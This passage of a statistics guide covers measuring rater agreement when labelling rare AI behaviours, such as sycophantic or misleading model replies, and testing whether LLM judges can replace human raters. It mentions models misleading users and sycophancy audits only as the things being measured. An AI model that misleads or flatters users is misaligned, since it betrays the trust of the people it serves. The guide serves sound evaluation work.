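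| A certain share of outputs shows the behaviour | Each rater's yes rate | Average pairwise agreement |
| Raters can pick out the outputs that show the behaviour | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Positive agreement and the number of yeses |
| An LLM judge can replace people | The judge's error rates on yeses and on noes | A test of replacement |

High agreement is weak support for a reported yes rate when yeses are rare. Two raters who agree on 95% of items can have yes rates up to five points apart. If their average is 5%, one rate could be 2.5% and the other 7.5%, so the reported rate would depend on whose labels the evaluator used.

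A report that makes a claim about recognising the behaviour should lead with a chance-corrected statistic, provided there are enough yeses. For two raters with a 5% yes rate, the large-sample formula gives a kappa of 0.6 a margin of error of about ±0.2 when the raters give 34 yeses between them, and ±0.3 when they give 15. About thirty yeses is a reasonable minimum, though any cut-off is a judgement call. Krippendorff's rule is stricter. Under this rule, according to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, two coders need 139 codings to establish an alpha of at least 0.80 at the 5% significance level if each category takes a quarter of the answers. The same formula gives about 560 for a category that takes 5%.

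With fewer yeses, an evaluator should not make claims about how reliably the raters recognise the behaviour, however high the raw agreement is. If no rater says yes to any of forty transcripts, the evaluator can say that the raters would probably disagree on less than 7% of similar transcripts, but not that they would notice a misleading reply. If the raters have already discussed their labels, the evaluator can't use those labels to make claims about independent agreement.

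Readers can compare the raw agreement with the expected agreement from step 4, which is 84.7% for the twenty transcripts. The number of yeses also limits how much agreement can vary. With five yeses from three raters, average pairwise agreement would be 83.3% if no two yeses fell on the same transcript and 96.7% if they overlapped as much as possible. The observed 93.3% therefore falls within a range only thirteen points wide.

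Choosing the main statistic in advance matters because the alternatives give very different values. On the twenty transcripts, an evaluator who chose after seeing the results could report 0.56 (Fleiss' kappa), 0.92 (AC1) or 0.96 (negative agreement). The plan can still make the choice depend on the number of yeses, since an evaluator can learn little from that number alone about whether the raters said yes to the same items.

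*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of sycophancy in medical conversations, had a good plan for measuring agreement but reported a different kappa from the one planned. The researchers planned to test whether the average kappa between an LLM judge and each of two human raters exceeded 0.60. The raters labelled 480 items, about 48 for each medical question. Items about the same question tend to produce similar errors, so the researchers divided the sample size by 1 + 47ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a question. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the 480 items would carry as much information as about 143 independent ones. But the kappa they reported, 0.866, compares the judge with labels that the two raters had already reconciled, which may be easier for a judge to match than each rater's own labels.

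### Sound and unsound reasons

The best reason to lead with average pairwise agreement is that the claim is about how often raters gave the same label. An evaluator who gives this reason can't later cite the same 93% as proof that the raters caught every case.

An evaluator also has a sound reason not to lead with kappa if there are too few yeses to estimate the correction for chance, provided the report says how many there were. Readers can check this argument if the report says "five yeses, three of them on one transcript", but not if it only says "the sample was small". The argument doesn't justify using raw agreement instead, which still needs a claim that it can support.

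Skew is a weaker explanation for a low kappa than many evaluators assume. An evaluator can test it by calculating PABAK, which adjusts kappa for skew. PABAK is 0.867 for the twenty transcripts, so skew accounts for most of the shortfall, but it was −0.02 for the question of who wrote the Frankentexts, where skew does not explain the low agreement. In an appendix on TraceJudgeBench, Zhao and colleagues say they could release kappa values if needed. Publishing the full table of the two annotators' answers would let readers calculate kappa themselves.

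A low kappa is not a good reason to drop the statistic, since some readers need to know that the raters seldom said yes to the same items. Precedent is not a good reason either. OpenAI used raw agreement in GDPval, but its experts were choosing between two pieces of work, not looking for a rare behaviour. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, the bar-length experiment, favoured percent agreement, but its participants had no reason to expect that most answers would be no.

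Reasons for preferring kappa need the same scrutiny. Kappa doesn't cope with imbalance between yes and no judgements, but *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, a study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, chose it on the grounds that it does. The kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and without the yes counts a reader can't tell how much of that range reflects imbalance.

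*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better reason for its main statistic, Fleiss' kappa. Raters can reach high percent agreement by matching on noes without agreeing on the harder positive cases. The reason suits a study meant to find positive cases, but the 96 papers that two people and an LLM pipeline labelled may contain too few of them.

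*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets a low kappa in the same way. Three LLM evaluators agreed on most answers in the Resource category because nearly all were "false", but their kappas were low. The researchers concluded that the models did not agree on which answers deserved the rare label. This fairly describes the answers they collected, but if few were positive, it would be weak evidence about how the models would label others.

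### An audit of 24 papers and its checklist

Rao and Callison-Burch, whose review found so few explanations for agreement figures, coded each paper by the kind of judgement it used. Eleven papers mainly used graded scores, seven compared pairs of outputs, three used yes/no labels, two used panels of judges, and one mixed several kinds of data.

The audit provides less evidence about small yes/no data sets, since only three of the papers fall mainly in that group. One of the checklist's main points is a warning against reporting several equivalent correlations on raw yes/no labels. The warning is algebraically correct, but the audit records no paper that did this, so it doesn't show that the mistake is common.

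Most of the eleven items on the checklist apply to yes/no judgements of AI outputs, and three concern abstentions. In one example, a judge and a human label 100 items, and each answers "cannot assess" for 20. Accuracy is 71% if the evaluator leaves out every item on which either abstained, 70% if abstentions count as noes, and 60% if "cannot assess" counts as a third answer. Rao and Callison-Burch ask evaluators to say which method they used, report how often raters abstained and, if they exclude abstentions, give the share of items that remained.

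Another item is whether evaluators pooled the criteria of a rubric or scored each one separately. Suppose one criterion gets a yes on 80% of replies, with a kappa of 0.9, and another on 5%, with a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but the kappa for the pooled answers is about 0.89 (Rao and Callison-Burch give roughly 0.85). Pooling can make useless raters look moderately reliable. Raters who answered at random, but at the right yes rate for each criterion, would have a pooled kappa of about 0.58 only because they knew which criterion was rare. An evaluator with rare criteria should therefore report each criterion separately.

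The checklist also recommends reporting accuracy together with kappa. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example with 10 true yeses among 100 items, the judge that misses half the yeses is 95% accurate and has a kappa of 0.64. A judge that answers no to every item is 90% accurate but has a kappa of zero, so kappa helps distinguish the two.

The advice is less helpful for very small samples. If the example had only twenty items, two would be true yeses, and a judge with no false alarms would have a kappa of 0, 0.64 or 1, depending on whether it caught none, one or both. Reporting "it caught one of two" gives the same information and makes the uncertainty obvious. An evaluator can still report kappa, but should give the counts first.

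The checklist does include the full two-by-two table of answers, which is the most useful item for small samples. For three raters, the equivalent is the number of transcripts with each pattern of answers, as in the four-row table for the twenty transcripts. Readers can compute any of the statistics from these counts. Under the checklist, evaluators should also report a criterion with constant labels as "not applicable", with its counts, rather than drop it or enter zero. For a panel of judges, the checklist includes a separate table of each judge's answers.

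### Other recent advice

In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for researchers who annotate language data, James (2026) calls percent agreement a useful baseline that is often reported with a chance-corrected statistic, and considers confidence intervals essential. This fits the procedure above, but the guide's comparison table can mislead because it describes Fleiss' kappa as highly sensitive to imbalance and Krippendorff's alpha as moderately sensitive. The two are almost identical on complete yes/no data, so switching to alpha does not solve the problem of skew.

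*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, favours chance-corrected coefficients more strongly. It treats them as the standard summary of categorical judgements and recommends alpha when ratings are missing. Judges can share a preference for whichever answer comes first. To detect this, the chapter suggests swapping the order of the answers and checking whether a judge still prefers the same answer.

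*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using balanced accuracy, rather than raw accuracy or kappa, to choose an LLM judge when the true labels are known. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true yeses that the judge marks yes and the share of true noes that it marks no. A judge that marks everything no scores 50%, however rare the yeses are. Balanced accuracy is a good way to compare judges, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few yeses. The judge in the Gemini sycophancy audit caught six of nine sycophantic replies and raised no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy was 83%. With only nine sycophantic replies, the share it catches is so uncertain that its true balanced accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 96%.

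### Why thresholds for kappa don't apply to raw agreement

Landis and Koch's labels for kappa, such as "almost perfect" for values above 0.8, are a common yardstick. Krippendorff's limits for alpha are 0.800 for ordinary use and 0.667 for tentative conclusions (from his 2004 book, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*). These thresholds are meant for statistics on which zero means chance-level agreement, so they don't suit raw agreement. Two raters who each say yes to a random 5% of items would agree 90.5% of the time, and if the thresholds were applied to that figure, it would count as "almost perfect" and pass both of Krippendorff's limits.

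The raw agreement that corresponds to a given kappa depends on the yes rate.

| Yes rate | Agreement expected by chance | Raw agreement at a kappa of 0.667 | Raw agreement at a kappa of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 89.3% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Converting the thresholds doesn't make them useful for small samples. Suppose two raters read forty transcripts and give four yeses between them. They can only disagree on zero, two or four transcripts. With two disagreements, agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.47, so only perfect agreement would pass either of Krippendorff's limits.

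The thresholds are also questionable for kappa. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that no single kappa value can show that labels are good enough, because the acceptable level depends on the decision, the number and frequency of the categories, and the consequences of disagreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* uses a minimum of 0.60 but notes that many texts require 0.80. An evaluator who reports raw agreement should leave out the threshold labels and compare the figure with the agreement expected by chance given the yes rate.

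### Adding likely positives to the sample

If yeses are rare, an evaluator can find more of them by using a keyword search or an LLM judge to flag transcripts that may show the behaviour, then giving the raters a larger share of these than of the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates the benefit with a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if the sample contained forty defects.

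Enrichment changes the yes rate, and so changes every statistic that depends on the mix of items. Suppose a screen flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and two raters read twenty flagged and twenty unflagged ones. Among the flagged transcripts, both raters say yes to ten, both say no to six, and they disagree on four. Both say no to all twenty unflagged ones. On these forty transcripts, their agreement is 90% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.76.

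To describe all 1,000 transcripts, the evaluator must weight each transcript by the number it represents, which is 2.5 for a flagged transcript and 47.5 for an unflagged one. Agreement then rises to 99% and kappa to 0.83. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to both observed and chance agreement in an audit of AI systems that match patients to clinical trials. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), a study of research assessment in Italy, gives the statistical theory. It estimates the population's table of answers from the stratified sample and computes kappa from that table.

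Weighting makes each unflagged transcript very influential. If the raters had disagreed on one of the twenty unflagged transcripts, agreement in the sample would have fallen from 90% to 87.5% and kappa from 0.76 to 0.71. After weighting, agreement would have fallen from 99% to 94% and kappa from 0.83 to 0.43. An enriched sample is therefore useful for studying how raters handle likely positives, but it can leave the population kappa very uncertain. The evaluator should report the two groups separately as well as the weighted result. Cases that the screen missed remain a risk because the raters read few of the unflagged transcripts, where those cases would be.

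### Adding raters

More raters give a better idea of how much trained people differ, but they don't add cases. If six people instead of three had read the twenty transcripts, they might have given twice as many yeses, mostly on the same few transcripts. When few transcripts deserve a yes, an evaluator gains more from finding more of them than from adding raters.

Extra raters can also improve the final labels. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends taking the majority vote of several independent judges, because random errors tend to cancel out. This works only if each rater is right more often than wrong on the items in question. Three independent raters who each catch 80% of true yeses will catch 90% by majority vote, but three who each catch 40% will catch only 35%. If raters often miss the behaviour, it is better to re-check every transcript that gets at least one yes. In the second example, this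 would pick up 78% of the true cases, though it would also mean more false alarms to check.

### Testing whether an LLM judge can replace people

When the aim is to replace human raters, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge does as well as a person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this, called the alt-test. The test needs at least three human annotators, and the paper suggests using 50 to 100 items.

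1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, see whether the LLM or the omitted annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's success rate is higher than the annotator's success rate minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
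4. Repeat the test for every annotator and correct for having run several tests.
5. Accept the LLM if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Ties are a serious weakness when yeses are rare. Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge that always gives the most common label can pass. On the twenty transcripts, a judge that always says no passes against all three raters with the allowance for experts. Against A, for example, both success rates are 95%, because the judge loses on the unanimous yes, wins on the transcript where only A said yes, and ties on the other eighteen. The result is the same with the rank-based test that Calderon and colleagues recommend for fewer than 30 items.

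Their remedy is to take the majority answer of the remaining annotators as each item's label, then weight the items so that each label counts equally. If a tie between B and C counts as a no, the unanimous yes gets half of the total weight in the comparison with A, and the always-no judge fails. But the effective sample size is then about 3.8 transcripts instead of twenty, so the weighting removes the false pass but doesn't make up for the lack of evidence.

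*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. For each item, the test draws a panel of at least three human answers and replaces one with the LLM's answer. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the human panel. It repeats this on thousands of redrawn data sets, though the researchers used 300 in their own experiments. By default, the LLM passes if the test can rule out an increase of more than 10% in disagreement (1 minus alpha).

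This test uses alpha, which makes it harder for the always-no judge to pass. Changing one answer on the unanimous transcript to a no cut alpha from 0.571 to 0.210, and the allowance here is only 0.043. But the test also has alpha's problems, including undefined values when a redrawn data set contains no yes.

In simulations with four labels, 88% of the LLMs that were better than the human annotators passed the test when there were 100 items, and 98% passed when there were 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse LLMs passed. Omar and colleagues say that yes/no labels need more items. They also recommend using the test only if the human annotators have an alpha of at least 0.2, because an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Across 20 real data sets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. On one of these data sets, which had known true labels,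 the test rejected all 36 combinations of LLM and prompt that were less accurate than people.

For rare behaviours, an evaluator should combine a replacement test with an enriched sample and report how many of the agreed yeses the judge also marked yes. Passing the test on twenty transcripts with only one agreed yes would not justify using the judge on thousands of others.

### A model paragraph

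For the twenty transcripts, an evaluator who wants to claim only that trained raters usually give the same label could write:

> Three trained raters independently read the same 20 transcripts and said whether the model had misled its user. All three said no to 17 transcripts and yes to one. Of the other two, one got a yes only from rater A and the other only from rater B. The raters gave 5 yeses among 60 answers (A 2, B 2, C 1), a yes rate of 8.3%. Average pairwise agreement was 93.3%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 99% for these three raters on similar transcripts. Raters who answered at random with the same yes rate would agree 84.7% of the time. Positive agreement was 0.60 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, but both depend on five yeses, and their bootstrap intervals are 0 to 1 and −0.07 to 1. The evaluators chose average pairwise agreement as the main statistic before rating began, because they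 claim that trained raters usually give a transcript the same label. Five yeses are too few to show how reliably the raters recognise a misleading reply, so the evaluators make no claim about that.
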